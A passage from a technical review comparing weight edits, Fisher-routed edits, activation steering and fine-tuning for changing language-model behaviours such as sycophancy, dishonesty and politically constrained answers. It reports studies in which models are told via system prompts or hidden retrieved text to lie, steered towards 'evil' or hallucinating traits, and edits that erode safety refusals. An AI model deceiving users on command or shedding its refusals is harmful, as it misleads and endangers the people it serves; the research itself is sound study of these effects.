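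Let v = (0.6, 0.8), F = (4, 1) and λ = 1. The ridge is 0.05 times the mean of F, or 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125. Adding it to each entry of F gives F̃ = (4.125, 1.125). Dividing v by F̃ elementwise gives (0.145, 0.711), whose dot product with v is 0.656. Dividing this vector by 0.656 and changing its sign gives the routed b in the table. The curvature penalty is ΣFᵢbᵢ².

| Edit | b | Component of b along v | Length of b | Cost |
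|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −(0.60, 0.80) | −1 | 1.00 | 2.08 |
| Fisher-routed | −(0.22, 1.08) | −1 | 1.11 | 1.37 |

Both edits remove the whole component along v, but the routed edit has a cost about a third lower, although it is longer. Applied to the same W as before, it gives

W_new = [[1.56, 0.33], [−1.17, −0.25]]

The first row, which writes to the sensitive coordinate, changes much less than under the plain edit, and the second row changes more.

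### How good the sensitivity estimate is

Like any diagonal Fisher estimate, this one misses sensitive directions that don't line up with the coordinate axes. If G = [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]], the diagonal entries are equal, so the routed edit is the same as the plain one. For v = (1, 0), that edit gives bᵀGb = 2.5, while the full matrix would give b = (−1, 0.6), which lowers bᵀGb to 1.6. In *Thomson*, routing visibly shifted the edits towards the coordinates with the lowest Fisher values, so these values evidently vary across coordinates in real models. How much further the full G would reduce bᵀGb is unknown.

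The estimate also weights all reference tokens equally, although the edit changes the output only where v·o is nonzero. For example, a coordinate may be sensitive on code but not on political questions. If v is active mainly on political questions, the coordinate's sensitivity on code hardly matters. Averaging (v·o)²gᵢ² instead of gᵢ² would account for this with little extra computation, but the estimate would have to be recomputed for each v.

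Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, test the same principle for steering at inference, using the full Fisher matrix instead of its diagonal. They compute the matrix at the current activation, then find the change to the activation that shifts a concept's score by a given amount while disturbing the predictions least. This change has the same form as b above. On Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, at early and middle layers, it typically disturbed unrelated tokens 1.8 to 3.6 times less than existing methods did for the same change in the concept.

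The most relevant comparison in *FishBack* replaces the Fisher matrix with the identity and leaves the rest of the method unchanged. In the median case, this made the disturbance 1.8 times higher on Llama and 2.5 times higher on Qwen, which is good evidence that sensitivity information helps. But the Fisher version caused more disturbance than the identity version in about 30% of the Llama cases. The concepts were also simple verb forms, such as "run" and "runs". The method needs a few hundred partial passes through the model for each case, whereas a weight edit must use one b for all inputs.

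### Realigning Qwen models on political topics

Chen and colleagues applied Fisher-routed edits to two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3.6-35B. On some politically sensitive subjects, such models refuse to answer, deny documented facts or give formulaic replies, although they discuss comparable questions about other countries. The edits were meant to make the models answer in line with the Public AI Constitution, a written set of values based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The realigned models are listed as Snowdon on the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* page. The same method is used in the first stage of training for the Thomson models.

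According to the model card for the smaller Snowdon model, hosted by FriendliAI, experts listed 866 topics in Chinese politics, society and international relations. These topics were the basis for 3,934 sensitive prompts and as many neutral ones. The direction v is the difference between the average activations for the two sets at the last token of the prompt.

Both models are mixtures of experts. Each MLP layer consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and only a few of them process any one token. The edits target individual experts. An automated search tried 201 combinations of direction, location and strength. It scored each edited model on its misalignment rate, which is the share of held-out political prompts that the model did not answer as intended, and on its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model over several tokens, on a broad set of prompts. A second search used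 plain edits, with the same prompts for finding directions and the same number of trials.

At every misalignment rate compared, the routed edits had a divergence 51% to 80% lower than the plain ones. This overstates the benefit of routing, because the two searches minimised different measures. The plain search minimised the divergence on a single token over a narrower set of prompts, and Chen and colleagues chose its best edits by that measure. They then rescored those edits with the broader measure, which the routed search had minimised from the start. Isolating the effect of routing would require running both searches with the same measure and changing only b.

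The second stage of training was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The preferred responses followed the constitution. After both stages, each model gained roughly 75 points out of 100 on Perspective Bench, a test on contested geopolitical topics marked by five language models, while average accuracy on 18 general benchmarks stayed within a point of its original value. The *Thomson* report gives no Perspective Bench score for the routed edit alone, so the 75-point gain is for both stages combined.

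A wider set of tests, run with the models' reasoning switched on, shows more side effects.

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B, original | Realigned | Qwen3.6-35B, original | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 78.5 | 91.5 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 89.2 | 87.7 |
| Average over all areas | 73.0 | 73.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 |

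The smaller model became more neutral with little loss elsewhere. The larger one lost 24 points on robustness and 17 on adversarial testing, drops that do not show up in the overall average. They are consistent with the general benchmark scores above staying "within a point", because those benchmarks were run without reasoning and measure abilities more than values.

Such an edit could easily damage safety training, because declining a dangerous request and avoiding a political question may use overlapping directions. According to FriendliAI's copy of the model card, the smaller realigned model still declined 97.8% of unsafe requests, compared with 98.5% for the original. A plain edit matched for realignment declined only 73.2%. But in the *Thomson* report, the plain edits level off below Snowdon's realignment score, so it isn't clear how the two were matched. The plain edits also had no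 preference training, which might have restored some of the lost refusals.

### Spreading an edit over heads and neurons

A single strength λ for a whole matrix applies equally to all its parts, even if only a few neurons contribute to the behaviour. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) divides the edit among individual attention heads and MLP neurons, using average activations and no curvature statistics.

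The method first finds a steering vector for the attention and MLP outputs of each layer, from responses that show the wanted behaviour and responses that don't. It then edits each component, which is either one head's output projection or one neuron's column of the down projection. For a component with weights Wᵢ, average input μᵢ and steering vector v, the steps are:

1. Compute gᵢ = cos(v, Wᵢμᵢ), which measures whether the component's average output points along v or against it.
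2. Set the strength to λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) × max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)), where ρ limits the total size of the edit and α controls how many components it leaves alone.
3. Add λᵢv̂k̂ᵀ to Wᵢ, where v̂ and k̂ are v and Wᵢᵀv scaled to length one.

For example, with ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, components with scores of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 get strengths of 1, −0.33 and 0. The edit strengthens what the first component writes along v, weakens what the second writes against v, and leaves the third unchanged. The average output of each edited component moves towards v.

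Since k̂ᵀ is a multiple of vᵀWᵢ, this is again an edit of the form b(vᵀW), with b along v. Sun and colleagues require that the edit change nothing at right angles to v, and prove that a rank-one edit must then write along v. Fisher routing relies on being able to write in other directions, which this condition forbids. In the numerical example, imposing the condition raises the penalty from 1.37 to 2.08. Writing only along v, however, needs no sensitivity estimate, whereas a bad estimate could make Fisher routing send the correction somewhere harmful. Nobody seems to have compared the two rules on the same model, although they would be easy to combine by setting the strengths with *Steer2Edit* and routing each write with Fisher values.

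Sun and colleagues tested truthfulness by checking whether LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct gives a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. "Other abilities" in the table is average accuracy on common-sense, programming and mathematics questions. The steering vectors depend on which of the model's own answers are labelled truthful, so Sun and colleagues repeated the edit with labels from a second language model.

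| Model | TruthfulQA | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| Steer2Edit, labels from QwQ-32B | 53.1% | 62.7% |
| Steer2Edit, labels from Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.6% | 66.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 39.9% | 66.3% |

The gain remained with the new labels, even though the two labelling models agreed on only 84% of the answers. The loss of other abilities disappeared, so it may have come from the first set of labels rather than the method. The score on a second test of factual accuracy also improved, from 41.5% to 54.2%.

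Sun and colleagues conclude from the AlphaEdit result that null-space constraints are too restrictive for controlling behaviour. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because their version of AlphaEdit changed one MLP layer while *Steer2Edit* could change heads and neurons throughout the model. Most of *Steer2Edit*'s truthfulness edit was in a few attention heads, which an edit limited to MLP layers could not have changed.

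Shortening a model's reasoning needed the opposite pattern, with small changes to many MLP neurons across the layers. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the edit cut the average reasoning length on MATH-500 from 6,675 to 4,045 tokens. Sun and colleagues say that the edit preserves accuracy, but their ablation tests suggest that it lowers accuracy on hard questions, evidently because much of the reasoning it removes is useful. One variant, which reads from W's largest singular direction instead of Wᵀv, left the reasoning longer and scored 67.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 44.4% for the full method.

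The ablations support some parts of the rule more than others. Across six models, the full method had the best combined score for behaviour and other abilities (0.43, compared with 0.35 for the singular-direction variant). Without the normalisation in gᵢ, the score fell to 0.04 because layers with large outputs dominated the edit. The dense edit, which changes every component instead of a selection, scored 0.08. In the truthfulness tests on Gemma-2-2B, however, the singular-direction variant and the dense edit both scored slightly better than the full method.

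Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, *Steer2Edit* beat the best steering method by 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on reasoning length. Their method had three settings to tune, while the main steering baseline had only one, its strength. The first pass of the search for *Steer2Edit* alone covered 125 combinations, so some of the advantage may come from the larger search. Giving each method the same number of trials, as in the Thomson comparison, would have been a better test.

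## Choosing between weight editing, activation steering and fine-tuning

Someone who wants a model to stop agreeing with users who are wrong could edit its weights, steer its activations, fine-tune it or add a sentence to its system prompt. Few experiments compare these options on the same behaviour, and most of those experiments use weight edits without curvature statistics. Recent work has applied curvature to steering, with promising results.

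### What to compare

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) uses the published literature to rate ways of adapting a model. It rates steering with difference vectors as specific (it changes little else), reversible and light on resources, but finds mixed evidence on how well it generalises. It rates fine-tuning as reliable and general, but resource-intensive and hard to reverse. It does not rate weight editing.

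Comparing these methods requires measuring both how much each one changes the target behaviour and how much general ability the model loses. Suppose steering makes 80% of answers honest and lowers the score on a knowledge test by 1 point, while a weight edit reaches 85% and lowers the score by 5 points. Neither is clearly better until both are adjusted to lower the score by the same amount and tested on prompts unlike those used to build them.

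A steering vector can be switched off for one request and left on for the next, whereas a weight edit applies to every request the edited copy serves. With either method, restoring the old model is easy if the original weights were kept. Keeping them is safer than subtracting the edit later, since rounding can prevent an exact recovery.

Steering adds almost no computation at inference. In an 8-billion-parameter model with a residual stream of width 4,096, adding a vector at one layer takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with roughly 16 billion operations for the whole forward pass. But the software serving the model has to support steering, while weight edits and merged LoRA updates need no special support.

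The choice also depends on who can undo the change. Users of a hosted model can't remove a weight edit or activation steering, but anyone who runs an open model can leave out the steering code. Removing a weight edit requires the original weights, a copy of the edit or further training. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) tested steering built into the weights and found that routine fine-tuning sometimes brought the old behaviour back even though the edit was still in place, so finding the edit in the weights doesn't show that it still works.

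### What each kind of change can express

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) compares small weight changes with small activation changes. In a SwiGLU layer with input x, steering x by Δx changes the outputs of the gate and up projections by W_gate Δx and W_up Δx. Fine-tuning changes them by ΔW_gate x and ΔW_up x, and also adds ΔW_down h to the layer's output, where h is the hidden vector. Steering before the layer has no equivalent of this last term, but steering the layer's output can add it.

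Adila and colleagues steer later, after the layer's output is added to the residual stream. This affects everything in the stream, including the attention layers' output, but it can't treat the layer's input and output separately if they lie along the same direction.

Suppose a one-dimensional layer computes F(x) = max(x, 0) and adds it to the stream, which then holds x + F(x). An input of 1 gives 2 and an input of −1 gives −1. Scaling the layer's output weight by α gives x + αF(x), which can raise the first result to 4 but leaves the second unchanged because F(−1) = 0. Scaling the stream by β multiplies both results by β. Setting the two results independently requires both kinds of scaling.

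The experiments compared full fine-tuning with training a small low-rank adapter after every block, on six tasks covering question answering, mathematics and long inputs. The table shows the average difference in accuracy from full fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Model | LoRA | Adapter after each block | Single trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
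| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The adapters had about a tenth as many trainable parameters as LoRA. LoRA was ahead on Qwen, although Adila and colleagues say their method consistently outperforms it. In a test of instruction tuning, the best adapter won 11.3% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo and the better LoRA run won 10.5%. The standard errors were about half a percentage point, so there was no clear difference.

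These results concern task accuracy, not traits, and involve no curvature. The adapters are closer to fine-tuning than to the usual kind of steering, because they need gradient training on examples, as LoRA does, and their output depends on the input. The last column is more relevant to the choice here. It shows that adding fixed vectors lost 3 to 5 points even when the vectors were trained, and a vector averaged from a few dozen prompts has no such training.

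### Subtracting two opposite fine-tunes

Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use fine-tuning to find a weight direction for a trait. Their method, contrastive weight steering, works as follows:

1. Ask the model simple questions with a system prompt that requests the trait, and again with one that requests its opposite.
2. Remove the system prompts and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers, using LoRA.
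3. Subtract the second copy's weights from the first's to get w = θ₊ − θ₋.
4. Add a multiple of w to the model to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

Subtracting one run's weight changes from the other's cancels anything both runs learn, such as the answer format. If the runs change two weights by (3, 2) and (3, −1), the difference w is (0, 3). The method computes no curvature statistics, so it does nothing to keep w away from directions that matter for other text.

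Fierro and Roger compared w with persona vectors, which are steering vectors built from the same kind of contrasting answers, and with ordinary fine-tuning on the answers that show the trait. They report that weight steering often generalised further than activation steering before damaging general abilities. On sycophancy tests that differed more from the training questions, activation steering was weak, especially at changing an answer's content rather than just its tone. When they steered towards "evil" answers, activation steering also produced more mismatches between the model's written reasoning and its final choice.

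They also tested a more practical problem, in which fine-tuning on mathematics questions had made a model less likely to refuse harmful questions phrased in a similar style. Weight steering with a narrow set of refusal examples restored some refusals, but activation steering with the same examples did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also generalised surprisingly well, so steering may not be necessary when one still controls the training.

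Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) provide an independent comparison in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*. They strengthened three traits (evil, hallucination and sycophancy) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. The table averages their results over the six model-trait combinations. A task vector is the weight change from a single fine-tune, so it is the closest entry to ordinary fine-tuning.

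| Method | Trait score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 6.1 | 70.0% | 77.8% |
| Persona-vector steering | 54.6 | 69.6% | 75.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 57.8 | 63.9% | 71.2% |
| Perin and colleagues' edit | 84.7 | 69.8% | 75.9% |
| Task vector | 81.4 | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| Contrastive weight steering | 88.9 | 69.0% | 65.4% |

Contrastive weight steering changed the traits most and also reduced mathematics accuracy most. Most of the loss came from three of the six cases. The worst case was the hallucination direction in Llama. Adding it lowered GSM8K accuracy to 36.1%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 0.3%, although subtraction only reduced MMLU from 68.3% to 64.2%. Since the model could still answer multiple-choice questions but solved almost no word problems, it had probably stopped writing usable solutions. Fierro and Roger checked for side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice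 tests, which could easily miss this kind of damage.

Some of the damage may also come from how Perin and colleagues chose the strength. For each method, they reported the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept the answers reasonably coherent. They did not take mathematics into account when choosing, and a weaker setting might have kept most of the effect with much less damage.

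Their own edit needs no fine-tuning. It adds a rank-one matrix to each attention output projection:

ΔW = αŝ(Σᵢ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ)ᵀ

Here ŝ is the steering vector scaled to length one, μ is the average input to W, and σᵢ and vᵢ are the singular values and right singular vectors of W. The signs ensure that, for an average input, the edit moves the output along +ŝ. With α = 1, the edit is as large as W, so α has a similar meaning in every layer. Like *Steer2Edit*, this method uses average activations and no curvature.

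Where activation steering ranks in the table also depends heavily on the model. For sycophancy in Qwen, it scored 90.5, about the same as Perin and colleagues' edit (89.8) and contrastive weight steering (91.0). It also preserved far more mathematical performance than contrastive weight steering (75.7% against 63.8%). For evil, it scored only 14.1 in Llama and 8.6 in Qwen.

Weakening a trait is usually the more useful goal. In one test, unedited Llama scored 92.1 for sycophancy. Steering lowered the score to 53.7, the task vector to 32.3, contrastive weight steering to 24.9, Perin and colleagues' edit to 14.6 and *Steer2Edit* to 5.3. *Steer2Edit* also lowered the MMLU score by 6 points, while the task vector lowered it by just over 1 and the other methods by almost nothing.

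### Rescaling weights by activation contrast

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, tried to make models answer truthfully even when told to lie. Their edit compares how strongly each input of a weight matrix responds to two sets of prompts. One set requests false answers to 25 easy questions, and the other requests true answers to the same questions. If input j has average strength F_j on the first set and T_j on the second, its contrast is

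c_j = vF_j − (1 − v)T_j, with v = r/(1 + r)

With r = 0.37, the contrast c_j is positive only if F_j is more than about 2.7 times T_j. For example, an input with F_j = 6 and T_j = 2 has a contrast of 0.16, but if F_j drops to 4, the contrast is −0.38. Each weight's score is its absolute value times the contrast of its input. In each attention and MLP matrix, the method multiplies the 4% of weights with the highest scores by 1 + α. Setting α = −1 sets these weights to zero, and with α = −1.25 a weight of 0.4 becomes −0.1.

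Only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights have positive scores, and editing these alone worked as well as editing the full 4%. The procedure uses no gradients or curvature, so it doesn't estimate how much each weight matters for other text.

The main test was LIARS' BENCH, with 537 cases in which the system prompt tells the model to deceive the user about a fact. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose settings on half of the cases and tested on the other half. They rejected any setting that raised perplexity by 15% or more. The ability scores are percentage-point changes from the unedited model.

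| Method | Honest answers | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight edit | 84.9% | −3.4 | −6.2 |
| Steering at one layer | 78.7% | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| System prompt asking for honesty | 77.4% | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Unedited | 63.0% | – | – |

These are averages over five small models. The individual results in the main table average 87.2%, not the reported 84.9%. The reported figure seems to include the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model from the appendix instead of the 7-billion-parameter one listed in the table. Without OLMo, the edit averages 90.9% and steering 84.2%, so the edit's lead is about the same.

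The edit had larger side effects than steering, particularly on instruction-following. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore chose the settings again, allowing each method to lose at most 2 points on MMLU. The edit still led the best alternative by an average of 7.7 points, so its advantage on this test doesn't depend on losing more knowledge. They did not repeat the check with IFEval, which measures instruction-following.

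Another concern is that the edit had more settings to choose from, with 30 combinations compared with 15 for steering and three for the honest prompt. These settings included the style of prompt used to build the edit, which was chosen separately for each model. When all five models used the same style, the edit's lead fell to 1.8 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it disappeared on a second lying test. The advantage is therefore likely to be smaller for someone without a good validation set for their own model.

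The weight edit did much better than steering on new prompt formats. In a separate experiment on four models, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built both interventions from 200 pairs of prompts in one format, then tested them in others, such as multiple-choice questions or a retrieved document containing a hidden order to lie. On new single-turn formats, the edited models were honest 95.8% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the steered models and 65.3% for the unedited ones. For Llama, the honesty rate in the worst combination of building and testing formats was 89.4% with the edit and 15.4% with steering.

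In longer conversations, the edit averaged 73.6% and steering 69.5%, but on two of the four models the edit was worse than no intervention. The methods also differed in how many layers they changed, since the edit changed every layer and steering changed only one. Steering several layers narrowed the gap on the original benchmark from 6.7 points to about 4.

The edited models still lied when honesty had a downside but nobody had ordered a lie. They also became less willing to state falsehoods for legitimate reasons, such as playing a character who holds a false belief. Compliance with such requests fell by 8 to 29 points on four of the models, usually because the model corrected the claim. Steering lowered compliance by 33 points on Llama but hardly changed it on the other models. The edit apparently removed something closer to obeying orders to say false things than to dishonesty in general.

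The same method also lowered the rate of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3% on prompts that requested them. Steering lowered it only to 50.9%, and a system prompt asking for fairness lowered it to 30.2%. Combining the edit and the prompt gave 11.9%, so there may be no need to choose between them. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on either behaviour.

### Using curvature to improve steering

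Curvature can also help to choose the steering vector. As in Fisher routing, the relevant matrix corresponds to G, and A is not used. This matrix has a few thousand dimensions instead of one for each of millions of weights, so Kronecker factors are unnecessary.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* uses a related matrix, the Hessian of a behavioural loss with respect to the steering vector. The loss is the negative log-probability of a token that begins the wanted response, such as "Actually" when the model should correct a user. An iterative method finds the sharpest eigenvectors from 12 prompts in about 40 seconds per layer. The proposed correction, sharp removal, subtracts the steering vector's component along the 15 sharpest eigenvectors.

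This component had 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, but a small component can account for most of the curvature. For example, if 2.6% of the squared length lies where the curvature is 100 and the rest where it is 1, that 2.6% accounts for 73% of the total. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing 2.6% of the squared length reduced the divergence from the unsteered model by a factor of three to four.

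Steering with the sharp component alone reportedly reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of three models, four behaviours and three layers. The wrong response was more probable on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the combination. This is weaker evidence of reversal than it appears, because the measure compares the probabilities of the right and wrong tokens only after steering. A model that already gave the wrong token a higher probability before steering would count as reversed. Random components also gave the wrong result on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions.

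The results for generated text are more convincing. Sharp removal beat the original vector in all 25 conditions tested, which covered sentiment, sycophancy and refusal of harmful requests. With the original refusal vector, Qwen2.5-7B refused 36% to 44% of the time, compared with 78% without steering and 88% to 98% after sharp removal. Reversing the sign of the original vector helped less, so a wrong sign does not fully explain the problem.

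Weaker steering could explain the sycophancy results. The original vector made the models less honest, and the vector corrected by sharp removal reduced their honesty less. The comparison used the same strength setting for both vectors, even though the corrected one disturbed the model less. Weaker steering cannot explain the refusal results, because the corrected vector raised refusals above the unsteered rate.

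Sharp removal applies a cut-off to the curvature, much as CrispEdit does for weights. The alternative is to divide by the curvature. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) uses the damped Fisher matrix at the chosen layer in this way to find the least disruptive change to the activations, much as Wang and colleagues did for verb forms.

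Picozzi tested whether one such change could be reused. For each of two goals, preferring true answers and avoiding sycophancy, he computed a change from four prompts and used four reference prompts to estimate the Fisher matrix. He then applied the change to eight new prompts, on four models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. When both versions had the same effect on the original prompts, the Fisher version disturbed the reference text about three to six times less than a version without curvature. The Fisher version also moved the average score on the new prompts in the right direction in every setting.

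The samples are small, and the score is the log-odds between two given answers, not a judgement of free text. The advantage also fell further below its predicted size as the interventions grew. The evidence on larger models is still limited to simpler concepts. In Wang and colleagues' verb-form tests, their Fisher method caused about 1.6 times less disturbance than the best existing method for each case on Llama-3-8B, and 1.5 times less on Qwen3-8B.

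Picozzi applied the same correction to LoRA and found an advantage that depended heavily on the baseline. On a 410-million-parameter model, fine-tuning with the exact Fisher correction caused 60 to 250 times less unwanted change than Adam for the same gain on the target. On a 70-million-parameter model, the advantage was only a factor of 1.57 over a stronger baseline, a tuned optimiser with a penalty for changing predictions on reference text. An ordinary penalty may therefore provide much of the benefit of curvature when the reference text is available during training.

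Some curvature methods need a lot of computation at inference. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*. For each prompt, it optimises a new set of steering vectors, applied just before the matrix that produces the logits. It generates several answers, scores them with a reward function, adjusts the vectors and repeats. A Fisher penalty keeps the predictions close to the original. To second order, the penalty on a vector is half the variance of the changes it makes to the logits, weighted by the original token probabilities. A vector that raises every logit equally has no penalty, because it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

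The method had the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. But with ten rounds of eight answers, for example, it would generate 80 answers to deliver one. Entesari and colleagues tested it on general preferences and programming, where generating many attempts can be worthwhile. For a fixed trait such as sycophancy, a single steering vector or weight edit takes far less computation.

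### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare a K-FAC weight edit with activation steering on a trait. The studies above either edited weights without using curvature or used curvature to improve steering or fine-tuning. The edits to political answers in Qwen used a diagonal Fisher estimate and were compared mainly with plain weight edits. We therefore can't tell whether a K-FAC edit of sycophancy would beat a good steering vector.

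An experiment could separate the effect of curvature from that of editing weights by testing all four combinations in one model:

| | Without curvature | With curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mean-difference vector | The same vector corrected with G |
| MLP weights | Gradient edit | The same edit projected with K-FAC |

All four should start from the same pairs of sycophantic and honest answers and have the same number of tuning trials. The reference data should contain ordinary conversations without sycophancy, so that the projection doesn't preserve the sycophancy. A second K-FAC edit should use an equally large random set of components, like the control in *CurvDelta*. A system prompt and a LoRA run with a penalty on reference text would be practical baselines.

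The strength of each method should then be set so that they all cause the same divergence on held-out conversations. The main result would be how often the model agrees with false claims in kinds of prompts that were not in the original pairs, including conversations where the user pushes back. Reliably distinguishing a 20% rate from a 25% rate takes about 1,100 prompts per method, many more than most of these studies used. Factual recall, simple arithmetic and instruction-following should be scored separately, because low-curvature edits have affected them differently.

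It is hard to predict whether steering or the K-FAC edit would work better, because the curvature of the directions that Noël linked to sycophancy is unknown. Steering would probably work better if the curvature is high. If it is low, the K-FAC edit should keep most of its strength with fewer side effects.

### Which method suits which case

The table summarises the evidence. "Activation-based edit" refers to edits that use average activations, such as those of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny et al. and Perin et al.

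| Criterion | Steering vector | Activation-based edit | K-FAC edit | Fine-tuning or LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength on traits | Varies greatly by model and trait | Usually stronger than steering | Not compared with steering | Strong |
| Transfer to new prompts | Unreliable | Good for single questions, mixed in conversations | Facts often depend on the prompt format | Depends on the variety of examples |
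| Lost ability | Small at moderate strength | Small to moderate, sometimes worse for following instructions | Large for deletion, usually small for projected training | Can be large without reference text or a penalty |
| Data and compute | Tens of prompt pairs, forward passes only | The same, plus a search over settings | Reference text, backward passes and eigenvectors | Many examples and a training run |
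| Inference cost | Negligible, but needs special code | None | None | None once merged |
| Can be switched per request | Yes | No | No | Only with a separate adapter |
| Who can undo it | Anyone who controls the inference code | Anyone with the original weights, or who can retrain | The same | The same |

It makes sense for an operator who controls the system prompt to try changing it first. Prompting needed the fewest resources of the interventions in the honesty tests and sometimes worked as well as the others. Steering suits experiments, and products where its strength has to vary between users or requests. Sharp removal takes under two minutes per layer and adds no computation at inference, so it is worth trying on any steering vector that has erratic effects.

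An activation-based edit makes more sense for a model that other people will run with their own prompts, especially when only a few dozen examples are available. It needs a validation set that includes legitimate uses similar to the unwanted behaviour, such as writing fiction when the edit targets lying. If the edit later needs to be switched on and off, Kunda and colleagues' method can convert a weight change into a steering vector, with some loss of accuracy.

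K-FAC edits are the best-supported method for correcting many facts, since CrispEdit outperforms ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA by large margins. Deleting low-curvature components suits removing memorised text that hasn't been identified, if losing some facts and arithmetic ability is acceptable. For traits, a K-FAC edit is still experimental, and a Fisher-routed edit, which needs less compute, is a reasonable alternative when a good activation direction already exists.

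Fine-tuning is the better choice when the desired behaviour is too complex to capture with one direction and many varied examples of it are available. Mixing in reference text, or penalising changes to the model's predictions on it, is worth trying before any curvature method because it is simple and has done about as well in some tests. Curvature is more useful when there is too much reference text to process throughout training, or when its owner can share statistics but not the text.

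## Testing an edit for side effects and persistence

An edit can appear to work because the test is too easy, or because the edit damaged the model so badly that it lost useful behaviours along with the unwanted one. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive, so an edit that fails an early test doesn't need the later ones. Most of the evidence comes from edits that used no curvature statistics, but the same tests apply to K-FAC edits.

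### Let the model write its own answer

Many editing papers, including CrispEdit in some of its tests, score edits by teacher forcing, which supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens at each step. Suppose an edit should make the model answer "Horacio Coppola" when asked whom Grete Stern married. Even if the model would start its own answer with a different name, teacher forcing supplies "Horacio" and gives credit for predicting "Coppola". It also cuts the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hides any errors the model would have added afterward.

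Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on six editing methods and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, making one edit at a time. In their realistic test, the model writes freely until it stops, and another language model grades the answer. They also built QAEdit, a set of questions that the models had originally got wrong.

| Dataset | Success, teacher forcing | Success, realistic test |
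|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 95.6% | 43.8% |
| CounterFact | 96.5% | 55.7% |
| QAEdit | 95.6% | 38.9% |

How far success fell depended on the method. For Llama-3-8B on ZsRE, ROME fell from 99.6% to 82.0%, while GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory module, fell from 99.9% to 3.6%. The GRACE models mostly gave the right answer and then continued with false information. After 1,000 edits in a row, average success in the realistic test was about 10%.

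Ikram and colleagues found the same problem with Adam-NSCL, which projects gradients using A alone. It did well under teacher forcing, but when the model generated text freely, only 16.6% of its ZsRE edits worked with the question-and-answer template and 1.9% without it.

Scores on facts that should stay unchanged can have the same weakness. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) notes that teacher forcing produces all the answer tokens in a single pass, so a mistake in one cannot affect the next. Comparing the probabilities of two prewritten answers is the equivalent shortcut for traits. This comparison is useful for computing gradients, but testing a claim about behaviour also requires generated text.

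### Use prompts unlike those that built the edit

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested an edit meant to reduce sycophancy on an unusually wide range of prompts. In each of two chat models, they set 1,000 weights to zero, about one in ten million. They chose the weights using 512 cases in which the model gave up a correct answer because the user disagreed. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss ℓ on such a reply by about −w ∂ℓ/∂w. They averaged this estimate over the 512 replies, excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, and chose the remaining weights whose zeroing was predicted to make the sycophantic replies least likely. The scores use gradients but no curvature.

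The table shows how often the models gave in to the user on new questions. "Steered" means that a difference vector was added at only the last token of the prompt, a fairly weak form of steering.

| Form of pressure | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Pruned | Steered | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Pruned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording as in the 512 cases | 57.4% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 50.3% |
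| More natural wording | 54.2% | 35.7% | 52.7% | 53.5% | 31.6% | 49.9% |
| User hopes for a certain answer | 57.7% | 38.7% | 40.5% | 73.6% | 36.0% | 68.7% |
| User pushes back after the answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 83.2% | 38.1% | 14.8% | 33.3% |
| User offers an argument | 89.7% | 55.4% | 85.3% | 72.1% | 45.5% | 66.4% |

The edit made the models less likely to give in under every form of pressure, although the pruned Llama still gave in more than half the time when the user offered an argument. It did not reduce other behaviours that people call sycophancy, such as overpraising a user's work. Researchers who claim to have reduced sycophancy should therefore specify which kind.

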